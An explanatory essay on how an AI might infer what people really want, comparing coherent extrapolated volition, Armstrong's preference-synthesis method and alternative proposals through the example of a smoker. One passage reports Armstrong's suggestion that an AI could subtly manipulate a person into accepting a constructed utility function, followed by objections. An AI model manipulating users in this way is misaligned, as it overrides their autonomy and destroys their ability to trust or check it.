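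In other cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough to infer what someone would want. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. This conclusion gives Fred's ideal of himself authority over his hatred, and Watson questioned that kind of authority.

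Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI to start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". Because such an extrapolation could easily go wrong, he suggested measuring how far to trust it:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Jonas would give up smoking in 60% of the ways his reflection might go and keep smoking in the rest, the spread is large.
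- Muddle is how far the result contradicts itself. Jonas is muddled if he would resent help when he got it and resent the lack of help when he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short if Jonas would readily agree, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI would need less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He would let this count against destroying cheesecakes, but not in favour of filling people's lives with them. He would weigh the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

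Yudkowsky's proposal describes a goal for an AI but not a way to calculate it. He calls the calculation "something complicated", and jokes that somebody could claim to extrapolate a person's volition by imagining a potted plant in their place and interpreting the movement of its leaves. That procedure is easy to reject, but the proposal gives little help in choosing between two more sensible procedures that disagree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people's values may not converge, and that Yudkowsky considered his text obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents the idea as something to attempt, but only with an extremely advanced AI, and only if its developers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

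### Armstrong's method for combining a person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, published a more detailed plan in 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions and the method. Armstrong wants to construct an adequate utility function for one person at one time, and doesn't claim that people already have one. He wants a utility function partly because he expects it to remain more stable than a set of conflicting preferences if an AI modifies itself.

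#### Finding partial preferences

The plan starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. When Jonas imagines climbing the stairs without wheezing and thinks this is better than climbing them with a wheeze, he compares two situations that differ in one respect. This mental comparison is a partial preference, and it has a weight that represents how strongly he feels about it.

Armstrong's first normative assumption is that these inner comparisons are what we should mean by a person's preferences. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to them. In the discussion of his essay *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong added that he didn't think reflexes embody values. So if Jonas lights a cigarette without imagining anything, the act doesn't count, but his attitude to the habit does.

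One participant in that discussion doubted anyone could identify the comparisons. When Jonas imagines what his sister thinks of smoking, his brain represents her disapproval, and an observer needs a rule for telling her opinion from his. The participant also expected most neuroscientists to say they couldn't find such mental models in a brain within ten years. Armstrong agreed that reading them directly was still close to science fiction, but thought the definition useful because it explains when other evidence fails. For example, what Jonas says is good evidence of the comparisons in his mind if he is being honest, but poor evidence if he is talking to his insurer.

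At any moment, Jonas has only a few comparisons in mind. Armstrong would infer the rest from how Jonas would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions must be short because a long conversation could create new preferences instead of revealing the ones he already has. This assumes that Jonas's quick answers should count for more than those he would reach after a week of argument, which is nearly the opposite of what Harsanyi assumed.

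#### Weighting and combining them

Suppose the questions produce these comparisons, with invented weights:

| What Jonas prefers | Counts towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A cigarette after dinner to none | Smoking | 5 |
| Smoking breaks with colleagues to sitting alone | Smoking | 2 |
| Climbing stairs without wheezing to wheezing | Quitting | 2 |
| Being healthy to being ill when his daughter grows up | Quitting | 4 |

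If we simply add the weights, smoking wins by 7 to 6.

Jonas would also rather not want cigarettes, which is a meta-preference, or a preference about his preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* uses an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes to show how Armstrong would treat meta-preferences. They change the weights of other preferences but add nothing to the total themselves. If Jonas's meta-preference has a weight of 3, it lowers the weight of the after-dinner cigarette from 5 to 2, and quitting wins by 6 to 4. A weight of 5 or more would reduce the cigarette's weight to zero.

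This is a compromise between Frankfurt's view and Watson's objection. A meta-preference can influence the result, but a weak one can't outweigh a strong ordinary desire. If Jonas's wish to be free of cigarettes had a weight of only half a point, smoking would still score higher, by 6.5 to 6.

The result also depends on how we generalise each comparison. Jonas may enjoy the breaks for the company, and he could go outside with his colleagues without smoking. The 2 points then count towards both options, and quitting wins by 8 to 7 even without the meta-preference. Armstrong would leave much of this to machine learning, which would group similar preferences and extend them to new situations. A reader objected that someone can value conscious happiness without knowing which physical systems are conscious, and that current machine learning couldn't work that out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't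 yet do this.

Putting the weights on one scale is also difficult. The robot had no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one elsewhere, so the method gave the two groups of situations the same average value. As a result, the robot's utility function gave some eggs a positive value just for being on the belt, although common sense suggests that no egg should have a positive value. If Jonas has never compared his daughter's future with a pleasant evening, someone has to choose a similar default for him.

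Armstrong would correct preferences that rest on false beliefs. If Jonas smokes because he wrongly believes it keeps him slim, Armstrong would keep Jonas's wish to be slim and drop the preference for cigarettes derived from it. Armstrong would not correct values in this way, so a selfish person's utility function would remain selfish unless that person had a strong enough wish to be less selfish.

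#### Including his dislike of being told

Jonas's dislike of being told to stop smoking is about how other people treat him, not a preference for smoking, so it should count when comparing the actions a machine might take. This example gives being told a penalty of 4 and assumes that both telling him to stop and helping him when he asks would work.

| What the machine does | Score before the meta-preference | Score after it |
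|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone, and he keeps smoking | 7 | 4 |
| Tells him to stop, and he does | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Helps him when he asks, and he stops | 6 | 6 |

The meta-preference changes the best option from leaving him alone to helping him when he asks. Telling him to stop is the worst option in both columns, although he wants to quit.

Jonas may also want to be someone who quit by his own efforts. Armstrong calls such wishes identity preferences and thinks they may be too fragile to simply add to other preferences, because a large enough gain in comfort could then make up for losing everything Jonas values about himself. He suggests combining the two with a smoothed minimum, so that the total stays low if either is very low.

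The method can't easily handle a stronger form of Jonas's dislike, in which he would reject any conclusion about what he "really" wants simply because a machine reached it. Armstrong lists this as an unsolved problem. He suggests involving the person in constructing the utility function. More controversially, he suggests that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel more. A worse problem is that if the AI is allowed to change Jonas until he agrees, his agreement no longer tests whether it understood him.

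### Preferences constructed by the question

Armstrong assumes that short questions mostly reveal preferences that already exist. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in experiments from the early 1970s that a question can help create the preference it measures. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of $10 and a bet with a 10% chance of $90 both pay $9 on average. Many people choose the first when asked which they would rather play, yet demand a higher price to sell the second. People focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

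Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review this and related research, including surveys in which the order of the questions affected the answers. They conclude that asking about a preference also helps to form it. If so, there may be no earlier preference for a machine to find. Jonas might give a weight of 5 when asked how much he would miss his cigarette after dinner, and a different figure when asked how much he would pay to be free of it, and neither figure may have existed before he was asked.

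Some preferences are less prone to this instability than others, though. No wording is likely to make Jonas indifferent to whether he lives to see his daughter grow up. A machine could ask about the same thing in several ways and give more weight to answers that agree more closely. Armstrong's robot example includes such a rule, which subtracts the standard deviation of a preference's measurements from its weight. If Jonas's enjoyment of the breaks had an average weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, its weight would fall to zero, whereas an average weight of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would fall only to 3.5.

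The rule gives less weight to preferences that vary. This is reasonable for bets, but people also waver about decisions that matter enormously to them, such as whether to have a child. Giving those preferences little weight would treat hard decisions as unimportant.

### The missing inner rational agent

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological errors from their choices. They argued that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

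Some preferences may depend on the situation even after reflection. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. He may know everything relevant about both, have reasoned correctly, and simply feel more like eating whatever is in front of him. If so, treating his choice as an error won't reveal which he really prefers, because better reasoning wouldn't give him a preference that is independent of the display. Similarly, someone may want to smoke when he is in a pub but not when he is at his sister's house, and he may have no calmer, more considered view that settles which he really wants.

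This objection seems right when we can identify a mistake only by assuming that a rational person would be consistent. It has much less force when a person is wrong by his own standards. Fred, for example, wants the diamond but has the wrong box. Some people in the lottery experiments saw that their choices broke a rule they had accepted, and changed their choices. We can help in such cases without assuming that people have a complete set of consistent underlying preferences.

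Armstrong can also reply that he is constructing a utility function, not uncovering one. But then, if Jonas disagrees with the result, Armstrong can't defend it as what Jonas really wanted. He can only say that the method is a good way to turn Jonas's conflicting preferences into something an AI can act on. Jonas might prefer a method that left some conflicts unresolved.

### Different conclusions from the same arguments

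Even if Jonas can think for as long as he likes, his conclusion may depend on the order in which he hears the arguments. Suppose his support for quitting starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An argument about health moves it halfway from its current value to 1, and one about enjoying life moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | After one argument | After both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, then enjoyment | 0.75 | 0.375 | Keep smoking |
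| Enjoyment, then health | 0.25 | 0.625 | Quit |

Jonas hears the same arguments in both cases, so their order would not affect his conclusion if he treated them as independent evidence about a fact and followed Bayes' rule. If the health argument tripled his odds in favour of quitting and the other halved them, even odds would become 1.5 to 1 whichever he heard first. But people don't weigh arguments this precisely. An early argument can also have the greater influence, for example if it persuades Jonas to distrust doctors before he hears from one.

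Yudkowsky allows for this with his idea of spread. He accepts that possible future versions of Fred would probably reach different answers to a hard enough question. A machine could simulate Jonas hearing the arguments in many orders and act only on conclusions he reaches in nearly all of them. Five arguments can be ordered in 120 ways. If Jonas decided to quit in 115 of them, the order would matter little. If he did so in only 60, there would be no single answer to what he would want on reflection, and the machine should not act as if there were one.

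We can't check such a simulation properly, because the real Jonas can hear the arguments for the first time only once. We could compare at most one of the 120 predictions with what he did. Researchers could randomly assign similar people to hear the arguments in different orders, but that would show how much order matters on average, not how it would have affected Jonas. Armstrong avoids long reflection partly because he thinks it can make a person's values drift at random. His short questions reduce that risk, but they make the result depend on when we ask. Jonas might give the after-dinner cigarette a weight of 5 at nine in the evening and 2 the next morning.

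### Standards, reasons and influence as alternatives

Some researchers respond to these problems by giving the machine something other than a person's preferences to aim at.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should serve one person by satisfying that person's preferences, or many people by satisfying their combined preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that there may be no set amount of one value that makes up for a loss of another. Suppose smoking gives Jonas 7 for pleasure and 2 for health, while quitting gives him 3 and 8. If he can't say how much pleasure a point of health is worth, neither option is better overall. A method that adds the scores would still pick quitting, by 11 to 9, because it treats a point of health as equal to a point of pleasure.

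They propose that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good general assistant might answer Jonas's questions about nicotine patches honestly and order the cigarettes he asks for, while a good medical assistant might bring up smoking at a check-up even if he doesn't. To find such standards, developers would need to ask users, doctors, relatives and others how assistants ought to behave, and consult the relevant laws and professional rules. This information is easier to collect than the comparisons in Jonas's head.

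But Jonas's wife may think that a good assistant would refuse to order cigarettes, while the tobacco company may think that a good assistant would never mention the risks. Someone has to decide whose views count and what to do if people don't agree. Even with an agreed standard, the assistant would still have to work out what Jonas wants, such as whether he would like patches or gum.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people want things and distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, social pressure and addiction. An ordinary preference ranking can place quitting above smoking, but it can't show that Jonas wants to be healthy in order to be there for his daughter. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks about health, and an assistant establishes that the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. An assistant that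 knew Jonas's reason might suggest evening walks with his daughter, an idea it would not get from a ranking of smoking and quitting.

Such a model would need conversations in which people explain their reasons, and probably evidence of whether they still accept those reasons later. It would also need a rule for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues refer to what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. This standard would work well enough for Jonas's love of his daughter. But if most people see smoking only as an addiction, the standard would be less fair to a man who has thought about smoking for years and sincerely regards it as one of the great pleasures of life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

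#### Judging how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran start from the fact that a machine will influence people's preferences whatever it does. They would let it pursue an estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes him. It should not increase the conflict between his momentary wants, goals, identity and values, or make his factual beliefs less accurate. He should be able to endorse what happened when he looks back. When its estimate of what he wants is uncertain, the machine should keep his options open.

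They also limit the total amount of influence. The machine compares how his preferences would develop with it and without it, and adds up the differences:

total influence = Σ distance(expected preferences with the machine, expected preferences without it) ≤ B

B is the largest total allowed. Suppose we measure only how much Jonas wants to smoke, from 0 to 10, and compare two machines over four weeks.

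| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Quitting assistant that he asked for | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| Shop assistant that promotes cigarettes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

With B set to 6, this limit forbids the quitting assistant that Jonas asked for and allows the shop assistant, which strengthens his craving. The other limits might rule out the shop assistant, since it increases the conflict between his craving and his wish to quit. But the quitting assistant would still be forbidden, because a machine has to satisfy every limit. Kanwal and Tran also cap the difference at any one time, which they describe as limiting the speed of change. As written, the cap limits only the size of the difference, so a sudden change of 3 points and a gradual one are equally acceptable.

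One remedy is to choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for cases such as addiction, and that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. If we compared the quitting assistant with a good human counsellor, its influence might be close to zero. But choosing a counsellor as the baseline assumes that Jonas ought to get help with quitting, which is much of what the method was meant to determine.

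The result of the looking-back test also depends on when Jonas looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge events by the person's preferences at the end of the period, so a machine that turned Jonas into a contented smoker could pass, much as a chatbot might earn high ratings by changing its user's tastes. The limit on influence is partly meant to prevent this. To apply all these limits, researchers would need to measure Jonas's wants, values and beliefs repeatedly over months and estimate how they would have developed without the machine. They could estimate average effects by giving the machine to some people and not to others, but the effect on Jonas alone would remain a guess. Each round of questions might also change him a little.

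### The case for respecting ordinary choices

Any method that distinguishes what Jonas chooses from what he would choose on reflection gives someone a reason to overrule him. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know a person's "real" self can ignore that person's actual wishes and bully them in its name. A sincere helper who was mistaken about what Jonas would want could do the same. A company that sells nicotine gum would also benefit from finding that he truly wanted to quit, and a tobacco company from finding that he didn't.

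Yudkowsky argued that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not apply the same rule to an extremely powerful AI. He thought a genie would not be helping Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted.

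Sugden defends ordinary choice without assuming that people are rational. He argues that people have an interest in being able to get what they want when they want it, even if their wants are inconsistent. The customer in the cafeteria may be glad to have both cake and fruit available without having a stable preference between them. On this view, Jonas should be able to buy a cigarette without proving that it fits a considered plan for his life.

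This defence is strongest when the choice mainly affects the chooser and he can change his mind later. Smoking is an awkward case, because any single cigarette does little harm but years of them may do harm that Jonas can't undo. One advantage of the defence is that Jonas can learn from his choices, whereas he learns little if a machine quietly removes his bad options. But it doesn't settle what to do when two of his choices conflict. If Jonas tells his assistant on Sunday to refuse to order cigarettes for a month, and on Wednesday tells it to buy some, it has to disobey one of his instructions.

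Even without a theory of Jonas's true self, the assistant could do better than guess. On Sunday it could ask him what it should do if he changes his mind, and whether he wants a way out, such as being able to cancel after a day's delay. He might choose the delay, which would stop him from acting on an hour-long craving but not on a change of mind that lasts until Thursday. The rule would still give his Sunday decision some authority over what he wants on Wednesday, but he would have set its terms himself. If he decided after a day's thought that he would rather smoke, the assistant would have to accept that.
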